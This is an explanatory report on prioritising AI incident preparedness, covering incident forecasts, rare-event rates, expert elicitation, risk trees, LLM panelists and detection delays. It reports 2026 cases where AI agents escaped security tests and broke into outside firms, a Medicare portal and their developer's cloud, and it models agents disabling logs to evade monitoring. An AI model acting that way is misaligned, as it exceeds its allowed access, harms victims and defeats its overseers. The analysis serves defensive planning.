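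The middle forecast for 2030 is 1,902 recorded incidents, with a 90% interval from about 1,250 to 2,500. The forecasters describe this as a 6- to 11-fold rise from 215 incidents, which they give as the 2025 figure. In their table, however, 215 is the total for 2024, and the forecast for 2025 is 302. Measured from 302, the rise is between four- and eightfold.

The AI Index count for 2025 is 362, which is 20% above the forecast of 302. The two figures are not quite comparable because the database keeps adding old incidents, which has raised its 2024 count from 215 to 233. Comparing growth rates avoids most of this problem. The model predicted growth of 40% from 2024 to 2025, and recorded incidents grew by 55%. The model's forecasts were also 5% to 19% too low when the forecasters tested it on 2022, 2023 and 2024, using only earlier data each time. The model has therefore been too low in all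 four years, and it may tend to underestimate the number of reports.

The interval is less reliable than the direction. The forecasters adjusted its width until it covered all three test years, so covering them is not evidence of good calibration. Even 80% intervals would cover all three years about half the time. The model also prevents any category from shrinking after 2025, so it could not predict that a new safeguard would make some kind of incident rarer.

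### Growth in harm and growth in reporting

The forecast covers only recorded incidents, but a planner cares about all incidents that occur. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters that a case must pass to be counted. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. If 70% of cases get through each filter, the database records 12% of them. If 80% get through each, it records 26%, so the count more than doubles with no change in harm.

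Some classes of incident are also more likely than others to pass the filters. A chatbot's shocking reply to an English-speaking user is likely to pass all six, while a terrorism case that officials keep secret is not. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reliance on media coverage also gives too much weight to large companies from English-speaking countries. A ranking based on raw counts will therefore favour newsworthy incidents.

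*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes three corrections to incident counts, similar to those epidemiologists use for disease reports. The first divides the count by a measure of use to give a rate. The second adjusts for reporting delays. For example, if the database usually has only 80% of December's incidents by February, a count of 40 would be adjusted to about 50. The third uses Google search data to check whether a jump in incidents coincides with a jump in public attention. These corrections can't account for incidents that nobody reports, but together they should make counts from different years easier to compare.

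Trout and colleagues tried to correct for growth in AI use across the whole field. They combined four measures of incidents, including lawsuits and accounts that Anthropic banned, into one index, and five measures of use, such as ChatGPT's weekly users and business spending, into another. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the use index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. When they left out any one measure, the ratio still fell by at least 69%.

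This is decent evidence that use grew faster than recorded incidents, but weaker evidence that AI became safer. There are only three yearly data points, and the incident index mixes real harm with attempts that companies stopped. The researchers suspect that news outlets increasingly ignore routine AI failures, which would make the fall in the incident rate look larger than it is. The lead author also works for a company that insures AI systems. Even if the rate per use did fall by 80%, a response team would notice that the number of incidents nearly quadrupled.

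Surveying organisations directly avoids relying on news coverage. Stanford HAI, with the consultancy McKinsey, found that 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024 and again in 2025. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents therefore seem to be increasing, but more slowly than the database shows, and organisations have reasons not to admit failures even in a survey.

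For a single class, a team can at least write down what share of real cases it assumes the database records. Suppose the database has 40 cases of voice-cloning fraud one year and 62 the next, an increase of 55%. If those are 20% and 25% of the real cases, the real number rose from 200 to 248, an increase of 24%. Nobody knows the true shares, but a colleague can challenge these assumptions more easily than a bare count.

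### Classes with no recorded event

Many of the classes of incident that worry planners most have never happened. Zero past cases is a poor estimate of their likelihood, since the same was true of every kind of disaster before it first occurred.

Suppose three years of records contain no event of a given class above the damage threshold. If events occur independently at a steady average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3λ), which is about 5% when λ is 1. A higher rate would make an empty record even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about one event a year.

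That is a ceiling, and a team also needs a best guess. To get one, it has to choose a prior, which describes how plausible each rate seemed before anyone looked at the records. Statisticians often use a Gamma distribution because it makes the arithmetic easy. If the prior has shape *a* and adds no imaginary years of data, the average estimate of the rate after *n* events in *t* years is (*a* + *n*) / *t*. The Jeffreys prior, which is designed to influence the result as little as possible, has a shape of 0.5. With no events in three years, it gives 0.5 / 3, or 0.17 events a year. With a shape of 1, all rates start out equally plausible, and the estimate is 1 / 3, or 0.33 events a year.

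| Method | Events a year | Chance of at least one next year |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 0 | 0% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.17 | 13% |
| Gamma prior, shape 1 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 95% upper bound | 1.0 | 63% |

All four rows use the same blank record, so the gap between 13% and 25% comes entirely from the choice of prior. Both priors are defensible. If switching between them moves a class several places in the ranking, the records contain too little information to place it.

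Three years of records are too few to show much about how often rare events happen. If a class of incident happens once in ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in three years is 74%. If it happens once in a thousand years, the chance is 99.7%, which is only 1.35 times as high. To lower the upper bound to one event in a hundred years, the team would need about 300 years of records with no incidents.

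These formulas can also mislead a team that applies them to each class separately. Suppose a list has ten classes with no recorded events in three years, and the team gives each the Jeffreys estimate of 0.17 events a year. Together the classes should then produce 1.7 events a year, and the chance of three years without an event would be under 1%. If the team treats the ten as one group, the Jeffreys estimate is 0.17 for the whole group, or 0.017 for each class. Splitting a class that has no recorded events therefore raises its total estimated rate, so the team should calculate a rate for the group first and then ask experts to divide it among the classes.

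The bigger weakness is the assumption of a steady rate. *Dark Speculation* (2025) also makes it when modeling catastrophic AI losses as a number of events and a loss for each. The assumption is hard to defend for AI, though it might be reasonable for earthquakes. If use grew by the same factor each year to reach the 19-fold rise that Trout and colleagues measured, nearly 80% of all use in those three years was in the last one. If that growth continued for another year, and the risk rose in proportion to use, the upper bound for the fourth year would be about ten events instead of one, and the Jeffreys estimate would be 1.7 instead of 0.17.

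The assumption that incidents grow in proportion to use is a guess. A thief who wants a model's weights doesn't care how many people use the model. For some classes, the older records are almost useless because no earlier system could have caused the event. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, which means an eightfold increase in a year. A team that looked back from the end of 2025 would probably have found few or no cases of an agent escaping a test and attacking outside firms, but several organisations had one in 2026. When a class depends on a new capability, the team should count only from when systems first gained it, which may leave a few months of data.

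### Asking experts in a structured way

When there are too few past cases to estimate from, the team has to ask people for their estimates. Informal discussion tends to give too much weight to whoever speaks first or sounds most certain, and structured methods are meant to prevent that.

The IDEA protocol is named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The question has to be specific, such as "How many agent break-ins will cost their victims more than $10 million during 2027?" Each expert looks into it alone and writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. The group then compares answers, and a facilitator helps them understand why the answers differ. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator converts all the ranges to the same level of confidence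 and averages the estimates. IDEA keeps the independent answers of a Delphi exercise but adds open discussion, and the experts don't have to agree.

IDEA usually weights all experts equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do better on "seed" questions, which are mixed in with the real ones and whose answers the organiser knows but the experts do not. For each seed question, experts give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, so the true answer should fall between the outer two 90% of the time. Experts score well if their ranges contain the true answer about as often as they should, and among those experts, the ones with narrower ranges score higher.

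Suppose Ana's ranges contain the truth for nine of ten seed questions and Ben's for only four. A well-calibrated expert would do as badly as Ben about once in 7,000 tries, so Cooke's method gives Ben almost no weight. If Ana puts the yearly chance of model theft at 2% and Ben puts it at 20%, the plain average is 11%, but the weighted average is close to 2%, which could move model theft down a tier.

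Whether to weight experts by their answers to seed questions depends on the questions. For AI incidents, a team could ask about last quarter's count in a database, or about a test result that a laboratory has not yet published. An expert can be good at those and still have no special insight into an event without precedent. Another might be the only person on the panel who has worked on securing model weights, but be bad at estimating percentiles. A sensible precaution is to calculate the result with and without the expert weights and, if the two differ, find out why.

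Recruiting the experts is also difficult. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine may hold different views from the 34 who declined.

### Breaking a class into steps

Experts will probably give better answers about things they have seen. Few people can say how likely an AI agent is to cause $10 million in damage through a break-in, but an engineer may know how often agents find holes in a test environment. Probabilistic risk assessment therefore splits an unfamiliar event into more familiar steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, which combined two kinds of diagram.

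An event tree starts with an initial event and works forward through what could follow. Suppose laboratories run 1,000 long security tests with agents each year. In 2% of them, the agent finds a way out of the test environment. Monitoring fails to stop it in 10% of those cases. Half of the agents that get past monitoring break into an outside firm, and one in ten of those break-ins costs more than $10 million. The expected number of break-ins above $10 million is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.1 a year. Laboratories can measure the first two percentages in their own tests without waiting for a disaster, and they can update the result when monitoring improves.

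A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works back to its causes, which it joins with AND and OR gates. Suppose an escaped agent goes unnoticed only if an automatic alarm fails AND a human reviewer misses it. If each fails 10% of the time and the two are independent, both fail 1% of the time. But suppose both rely on the same activity log, and the agent disables that log in 5% of cases. If each still fails 10% of the time overall and their failures are otherwise independent, both fail 5.3% of the time, more than five times as often. Touzet and colleagues find that published AI risk estimates tend to overlook connections of this kind.

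Bayesian networks can represent dependencies between steps. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the probability of each step depends on what happened at earlier steps. This requires estimating more probabilities, and a step that depends on five earlier yes-or-no events needs 32 separate estimates.

Splitting an event into steps can also bias the estimate. Suppose an attack needs six steps and an expert, unsure about all of them, puts each at 50%. Multiplying these gives the attack a 1.6% chance of success. But an attacker skilled enough for the first step will probably manage the later ones too. If the later five steps each have an 80% chance once the first has succeeded, the attack's chance of success is 16%. Experts should therefore always estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and should also estimate the whole event directly as a check.

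The errors also compound. If each of the five numbers in the event tree could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result could easily be off by a factor of about twelve. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for bands, each an order of magnitude wide, instead of precise probabilities. That seems about right for a preparedness ranking, because bands can still separate an event expected every few years from one expected every few centuries.

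Wisakanto and colleagues also argue that these methods suit AI less well than they suit power stations. An engineer can list a power station's parts and look up how often each one fails, but nobody can break a language model down that way. An AI system may also fail by a route that isn't on the diagram. Adding up the probabilities of the listed routes therefore gives only a minimum for the probability of failure. A team could reasonably add a branch for unforeseen routes, though its probability will be a guess.

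### Language models as panelists

A detailed risk model may need thousands of estimates, far more than nine volunteers can supply. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) notes that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and that a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took years. Researchers have therefore started asking language models for estimates. The cyber-misuse study with nine human experts also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert then checked its estimates for implausible ones.

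*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the approach behind that study, describes four tests of the model's estimates, such as whether the estimated chance of a successful attack rises when the attacker becomes more capable. Estimates that pass such tests can still be wrong by a factor of ten, although a model that failed one would be useless.

Lorenz and Fritz checked estimates against known answers, using three published benchmarks that record how often AI agents succeed at security tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. They hid one result at a time and had a panel estimate it from the others. The panel consisted of five copies of one model, each given a different professional background, and the estimate was the average of their answers. For the two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, estimates correlated with the true results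 at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results.

This result is impressive, but on one benchmark, BountyBench, the panels could do well partly by knowing that some types of task are harder than others. Within a single type, the correlation was 0.71. On the other two benchmarks, the correlation disappeared when the researchers withheld the names of the agents and the benchmark, so the panels were relying on what they knew about particular AI systems.

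The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Each panelist gave a plausible range, and these ranges contained the true result in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. For a ranking, the range matters as much as the central estimate because it determines which classes belong in the same tier. Five personas also provide less variety than five people. In a repeat of the cyber-misuse study, the personas' answers differed by only 0.5 percentage points after they saw a summary of each other's views. The same persona's answers differed by 4.4 points across models, so a different model is a better source of a second opinion than another persona.

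Lorenz and Fritz also compared the panels with human experts on questions that have no known answer. In an earlier study led by Malcolm Murray, two groups of specialists estimated the chance that someone with an AI assistant could develop working malware. The two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first group's by 5.0 points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8, and both models ranked the cases similarly to the humans.

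Agreement was weaker on less familiar questions. In the repeated cyber-misuse study, the models and the humans differed on open-ended counts, such as how many criminals would attempt an attack. The researchers also repeated a well-known survey about melting ice sheets. For 2050, in the scenario with more warming, both models' central estimates of sea-level rise were about half the human experts' figure. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

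These results don't show that language models can estimate the likelihood of an event that has never happened. In the benchmark tests, a panel could see how similar agents had done and use their results to estimate the missing one. On one benchmark, CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden agent had done better than every agent the panel could see. An unprecedented incident also lies outside the range of known cases. Agreement with human experts doesn't show that a model's estimate is right, since both may have read the same reports and share the same mistakes. Newer models might do better, but nobody could confirm that for unprecedented events until some had occurred.

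Language models are more useful for the ordinary steps in a risk model, where similar cases exist and someone can check a sample of the answers. They can also help a team decide where to spend human time. In the event tree for agent break-ins, a team could rerun the estimate with each number set high and then low, then ask a human panel about the two numbers that change the result most.

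## Judging whether an incident would be noticed, attributed and acted on

A team has to judge how visible each class of incident would be, as well as how likely and how damaging. For example, two break-ins by AI agents can start the same way, but one victim might notice on the first morning and lock the agent out, while the other hears about it three months later from the company that ran the agent.

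A single visibility score from 1 to 5 works badly because detection, attribution and public attention often differ for the same incident. Planners also need to use the score differently depending on their jobs, since high visibility should raise an incident's priority for some and lower it for others.

### Scoring detection, attribution and attention separately

The table gives a scoring question for each part of visibility, and an invented event that would score high on that part but low on another.

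| Part | Scoring question | High here, low on another part |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | What is the chance that somebody who can act on the event notices it within a stated time, and who would that be? | An attack stops a water company's pumps. Operators notice within minutes, but may never learn whether the attacker used AI (low attribution). |
| Attribution | Once somebody has noticed, what is the chance that they work out within a stated time that an AI system caused it, and whose system it was? | A laboratory's logs show that its agent opened a small firm's account. The laboratory knows which model did it, but nobody outside hears (low attention). |
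| Attention | What is the chance that the event leads the national news, or prompts a parliamentary hearing, within a stated time? | A chatbot feeds some users' delusions for a year before anyone who could stop it notices. A lawsuit then puts it on every front page (low detection). |

The time limit for detection should depend on how soon the planned response must start to be useful. Cancelling an agent's passwords helps only in the first hours, while warning customers about stolen data may still help after a month. If the team is unsure which limit to use, it can ask experts for the chance of detection within a day, a week and three months. It can also ask who would notice the incident, which helps correct optimistic estimates. An expert who answers "the victim's security team" may lower the estimate after remembering that most small firms don't have one.

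The probability of attribution is conditional on detection, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. If a victim has a 60% chance of noticing a break-in within a day, and then a 50% chance of tracing it to a particular laboratory by the next evening, the laboratory has a 30% chance of getting a call within two days. A plan that depends on that call will go unused in most cases.

### Responders and policy planners need opposite weights

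Suppose two classes of incident each have a 10% chance of occurring this year, and an event in either would do $100 million of damage if nobody intervened. Both already have a response plan that prevents 60% of the damage if it starts in time. The classes differ only in that one is conspicuous and the other is hidden. The table compares what the same spending on better monitoring would achieve for each, and how often each would start a political debate.

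| | Conspicuous class | Hidden class |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody notices in time | 90% | 20% |
| Expected damage a year with the plan | $4.6m | $8.8m |
| Chance of noticing in time with better monitoring | 95% | 70% |
| Expected damage a year with the plan and monitoring | $4.3m | $5.8m |
| Saving from better monitoring | $0.3m | $3.0m |
| Chance that an event opens a policy debate | 50% | 2% |
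| Chance of such a debate this year | 5% | 0.2% |

A response team should give the hidden class more weight, because monitoring saves ten times as much there. Someone drafting laws to introduce after a shock should give the conspicuous class more weight, because it is 25 times as likely to create that opportunity. Engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis score as the response team would, with higher numbers for failures that are harder to detect. A shared visibility score will mislead one of the two planners, and averaging their preferences will not help either of them.

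A response plan also saves less when incidents are hard to detect. In the table, the plan alone saves $5.4 million a year for the conspicuous class and $1.2 million for the hidden one. A team that moves a hidden class up the list and then writes only a containment procedure has used its time poorly. The first steps for a hidden class should be to find incidents, for example by reviewing old logs or setting up an address where outsiders can report problems.

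Attention also matters to responders in one respect, because a conspicuous event brings hundreds of calls from journalists and worried customers. That is a reason to prepare a public statement, but the amount of attention is a poor guide to how much damage the event will do.

### Why some accidents get so much attention

Public attention follows the amount of harm only loosely. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people read an accident as a signal of what may come next. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because trains are familiar, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign that the technology is not under control. His main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter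 regulation and higher costs for the whole industry. In surveys, people's views of a hazard depended largely on how much they dreaded it and how unfamiliar it seemed. Accidents tend to be the strongest signals when both are high.

AI agents are still unfamiliar, and an Australian case fits Slovic's account well. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The portal held aggregated figures, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Even so, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Australia set up a task force and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discussed the breach while attending the UN General Assembly. A team that estimated attention from damage would have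 greatly underestimated the attention this breach received.

Slovic's argument also implies that attention should fade as a kind of event becomes familiar. Even if the first break-in by an AI agent leads the news, the tenth may not, unless it affects a new kind of victim. Attention scores therefore go out of date faster than damage scores.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied when attention leads to policy. He described a "focusing event" as sudden, relatively rare, and either harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come. Its harm is concentrated in a place or a community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, and found that the policy response depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use the attention.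 Earthquake scientists and engineers pressed for measures to reduce damage next time. Fewer such advocates worked on hurricanes, so debate after hurricanes was more about relief.

The Medicare breach only partly fits Birkland's definition, because officials learned of it before the public did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's first email and about five days before the public announcement. Government staff worried that the company would announce it first. The days before the announcement gave the government time to prepare its own account.

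### Would an AI warning shot work?

In AI policy, a "warning shot" is an event that alerts people to a much larger danger while they can still act. In 2026, researchers who advocate an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI published a framework for judging whether such events would succeed. It grades each possible event as a pass, a fail or uncertain on seven criteria:

- likelihood: whether the event is plausible at all
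- timeliness: whether it would come early enough to prevent something worse
- vividness: whether people would notice it and feel its effects
- suddenness: whether it would happen quickly enough to create a clear moment
- surprise: whether it would go beyond what people already expected
- attribution: whether people would blame AI, rightly or wrongly
- backlash: whether they would turn against further AI development

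Under this framework, a pandemic that somebody started with AI's help would be vivid, sudden and surprising, but hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI might carry no trace of AI's involvement. A chatbot's provider could search its records, but it may not have kept the conversation or may prefer to hide it. The culprit could also have spread the questions over several accounts and models. A timely response is doubtful too, because a severe pandemic would keep governments busy while AI development continued. Backlash against AI would probably be weak, since scientists would be using it to fight the disease. COVID-19 caused at least 15 million extra deaths, yet the researchers think governments have since done surprisingly little to prevent another pandemic.

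An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure would be easier to attribute, because investigators can recognise the speed at which an agent works and the agent's developer may find the activity in its records. Vividness depends more on the disruption than on the attacker's skill. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security community. An AI-assisted attack would seem less sudden and surprising, because cyberattacks have been getting worse for years and people expect more. The researchers expect most of the reaction to be better cyber defence, or action against a hostile state if one was responsible.

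They conclude that policymakers should not wait for a warning shot that leads to an adequate response, because one may never come. Their analysis of attribution is persuasive and useful to any planner. The backlash criterion depends much more on their aims, because it counts an event as a success only if it restrains AI development. An attack that led every water company to install manual controls would count as a failure under this framework, though a preparedness team would welcome the result. Such a team could instead ask, for example, whether the event would make people adopt the measures it has drafted.

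A long list of tests can also make success look less likely than it is. If an event had an 80% chance of passing each of seven independent tests, it would pass all seven only 21% of the time. But the tests overlap, and history suggests that an event need not pass them all. The ozone hole caused no deaths that could be tied to a particular day, yet governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole.

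Other writers are more hopeful. They argue that clumsy, partial failures are likely to come before a decisive one, because AI companies replace their models often and the models are very good at some tasks and poor at others. They also point out that governments respond much better to events than to forecasts. The best precedent is probably the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986, after which governments adopted international conventions on early notification and on assistance within five months.

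The response to Chernobyl had advantages that the response to an AI incident might lack. The fallout crossed borders, its source was clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft a treaty. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating but led only to a non-binding action plan.

The agent break-ins of 2026 are some evidence for the hopeful view. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the break-ins prompted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for an industry-wide slowdown, which the head of OpenAI endorsed. Information Age reports that the Medicare breach strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. These responses are calls and plans rather than binding rules, but the incidents that led to them did modest damage. Attribution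 was unusually easy because the companies said their own models were responsible.

### How long the 2026 incidents stayed hidden

The same incidents show how quickly people notice a break-in by an agent. The four cases below involve AI companies' own agents, and the dates come from the companies, one of the victims and the press.

OpenAI's technical report describes how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and 13 during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face was the first to notice. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the company's own monitoring had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. One blogger, Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, gives July 13 as the day the company cut off access.

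Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the attack on July 20 without naming a laboratory. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack.

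The delay in finding out whose agents they were may have allowed more harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on July 19 OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in the company's own research systems. They eventually gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets. If Hugging Face had been able to call every large laboratory on July 13 and ask whether the agents were theirs, OpenAI might have stopped them sooner. A list of phone numbers for such calls would cost almost nothing to keep.

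OpenAI also had earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff let the test continue. After another alarm on July 5, responders took a compromised system offline, and testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. An alarm that people look at and dismiss should not count as detection, so the scoring question refers to somebody "who can act", and a careful team will also consider whether that person would act.

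Outside reviewers did not settle whether the staff should have acted sooner. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that, among 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, Anthropic found six that had gone wrong, in three separate incidents. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic began the review on July 23, found all three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on July 27. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude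 broke out of its cage*, reported that two of the three organisations had not noticed the incidents.

*Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Gemini model broke into three companies in May. Irregular, the security firm running the test, told Google at the end of July. Google confirmed the incidents publicly on September 18, after the newspaper asked about them, and argued that they did not warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm. By then, Google was one of the few AI laboratories that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

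**Medicare.** The OpenAI agent entered the portal on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after reviewing its agents' past activity. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The government told the public on September 24.

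| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When the public learned | Days from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, the week of July 13; OpenAI, July 19 | July 16 (the attack); July 21 (whose agents) | 5; 10 |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic, July 24 | July 30 | 91–120 for the earliest |
| Google's tests | May | Irregular, by the end of July | September 18 | 110–140 |
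| Medicare portal | June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | September 24 | 97 |

In three of the four cases, the public learned of the earliest events about three months or more after they happened. Anthropic took a long time to notice but disclosed within six days of finding out. Google knew for about seven weeks before it said anything publicly. In the Medicare case, up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, another 29 before it told Services Australia, and 14 more before the government announced it.

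Each of these delays needs a different remedy. Better monitoring would shorten the first, a duty to notify victims would shorten the second, and having someone read the inbox at night would shorten the third by a day. A team that gives the whole class a single score of "poor" for detection will not see which delay to work on.

Of four victims in these cases, only Hugging Face noticed the incident itself. Services Australia and two of the organisations in Anthropic's tests did not. This suggests that a team should not rely on the victim to raise the alarm, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the share of victims who notice runs from below 1% to about 81%.

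### Testing triggers before an incident

The June 27 alarm shows why responders should decide beforehand which signs will trigger a response. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of these triggers and checked in April 2026 whether they would have caught ten known incidents.

Their system applies eight criteria in sequence. An incident can lead to escalation, which means that countries need to coordinate, or to an alert, which means that they should share information or offer help. The first criterion is whether AI helped to cause the incident. If it did, three kinds of event trigger escalation immediately, even if nobody has been harmed yet: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. Other incidents trigger escalation if they are severe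 and cross borders. Near misses can produce an alert, and several small incidents with the same root cause can count as one large one.

Five of the ten incidents led to escalation and two to an alert. The triggers screened out the other three, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Police had stopped the plot, but nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so it failed the first criterion. This requirement is worrying for preparedness, because confirming AI's role can take months and an emergency team can't wait that long, though it may be reasonable for a system that handles only AI incidents. A provisional escalation that lapses if investigators rule AI out would be safer.

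The triggers worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, and less well for harms that build up from many small cases. At one point, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, below the threshold of 4, so the triggers detected the problem only when the images were counted together.

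Sometimes no single developer has enough data to notice an incident. Suppose five developers each see about 20 suspicious conversations about pathogens in a normal month. A group then spreads its questions across all five, adding eight conversations to each developer's count. Random variation alone would produce 28 or more in about one month in 20, so nobody is likely to investigate. If the developers pooled their data, they would see the total rise from 100 to 140, and a total that high would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 months. Gomez and colleagues found that triggers based on patterns need this kind of shared view across developers.

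Pooling data among AI companies would still miss some patterns. Gomez and colleagues discuss a set of influence campaigns, linked to Russian military intelligence, that spread AI-written fake news through websites posing as real outlets. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors made the connection, and the researchers think even perfect data sharing would not have revealed it. For incidents like these, a planner needs contacts in newsrooms and intelligence agencies as well as at AI companies.

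Continuous harms make it hard to define when a response should start. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If any harm of this kind triggered a response, the response would never end, but a trigger that requires a discrete event would miss these harms. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal level of harm and escalating when harm rises well above it, as banks do with fraud losses. That would require companies to agree on what to measure, which they have not yet done.

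The test is limited because the researchers tested their own system on ten cases, and other assessors might have rated some of them differently. Two of the five escalations, for the Grok images and for psychological harm, are also uncertain because neither case reached the threshold of 4 in any single category of harm when the researchers applied the scale's numerical definitions. The scale has no rule for adding categories together.

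Their most important finding for planners is probably that, for most kinds of AI incident, nearly all the early signs are inside the company that built the system, which has the least incentive to report them. Google, for example, decided not to disclose its May break-ins. The law may not require disclosure either. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets its main thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. None of the four incidents in the table is known to have come close to either figure.

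### The incidents nobody has found

The table of 2026 incidents contains only those that came to light, most of them because somebody went looking. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion, OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and Anthropic then searched its records and found three more. OpenAI found the Medicare breach when it reviewed past activity, and Google's incident came to light after a newspaper asked questions. The table would therefore omit incidents at a company that never checked its logs and that no journalist asked.

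The table looks better than reality for several reasons. It leaves out the incidents with the longest delays, because they are still hidden. If disclosure often takes three months, it also leaves out many incidents from August and September, so an apparent fall in break-ins after July would be very weak evidence of a real one. In all four cases, an AI company or a firm testing its model ran the agents and could check afterwards what they had done. When criminals run their own copy of a model, no such company can check, so both detection and attribution should score lower.

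If two groups search independently, a team can estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose victims report 12 break-ins in a year, laboratories find 20 in their logs, and four are on both lists. Victims reported four of the laboratories' 20, or one in five. If they also reported one in five of all break-ins, there were about 60, and about 32 are on neither list. This method, which epidemiologists call capture-recapture, assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Conspicuous break-ins are probably more likely to be on both, so the true number would be higher than 60.

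Poor detection also weakens the evidence from a clean record. Three years without a recorded event put the upper bound on the rate at about one event a year only if somebody would certainly have noticed one. If people notice only one event in five, the bound rises to about five a year. Before a team moves a class down the list because it has no recorded incidents, it should ask who would have noticed one, because if nobody can answer, the clean record is hardly evidence.

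## Combining the three judgements into one order

Once a team has estimated the likelihood, damage and visibility of each class of incident, it needs to combine the estimates into one ranking. It can multiply probability by damage, place the classes on a risk matrix, multiply scores to get a priority number, or rank one class above another only when it is at least as bad on every measure and worse on at least one. These methods can produce very different rankings from the same estimates.

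The table gives invented figures for six classes. It assumes at most one event per class each year.

| Incident class | Chance a year | Damage from one event | Expected damage a year | Likelihood score | Damage score | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
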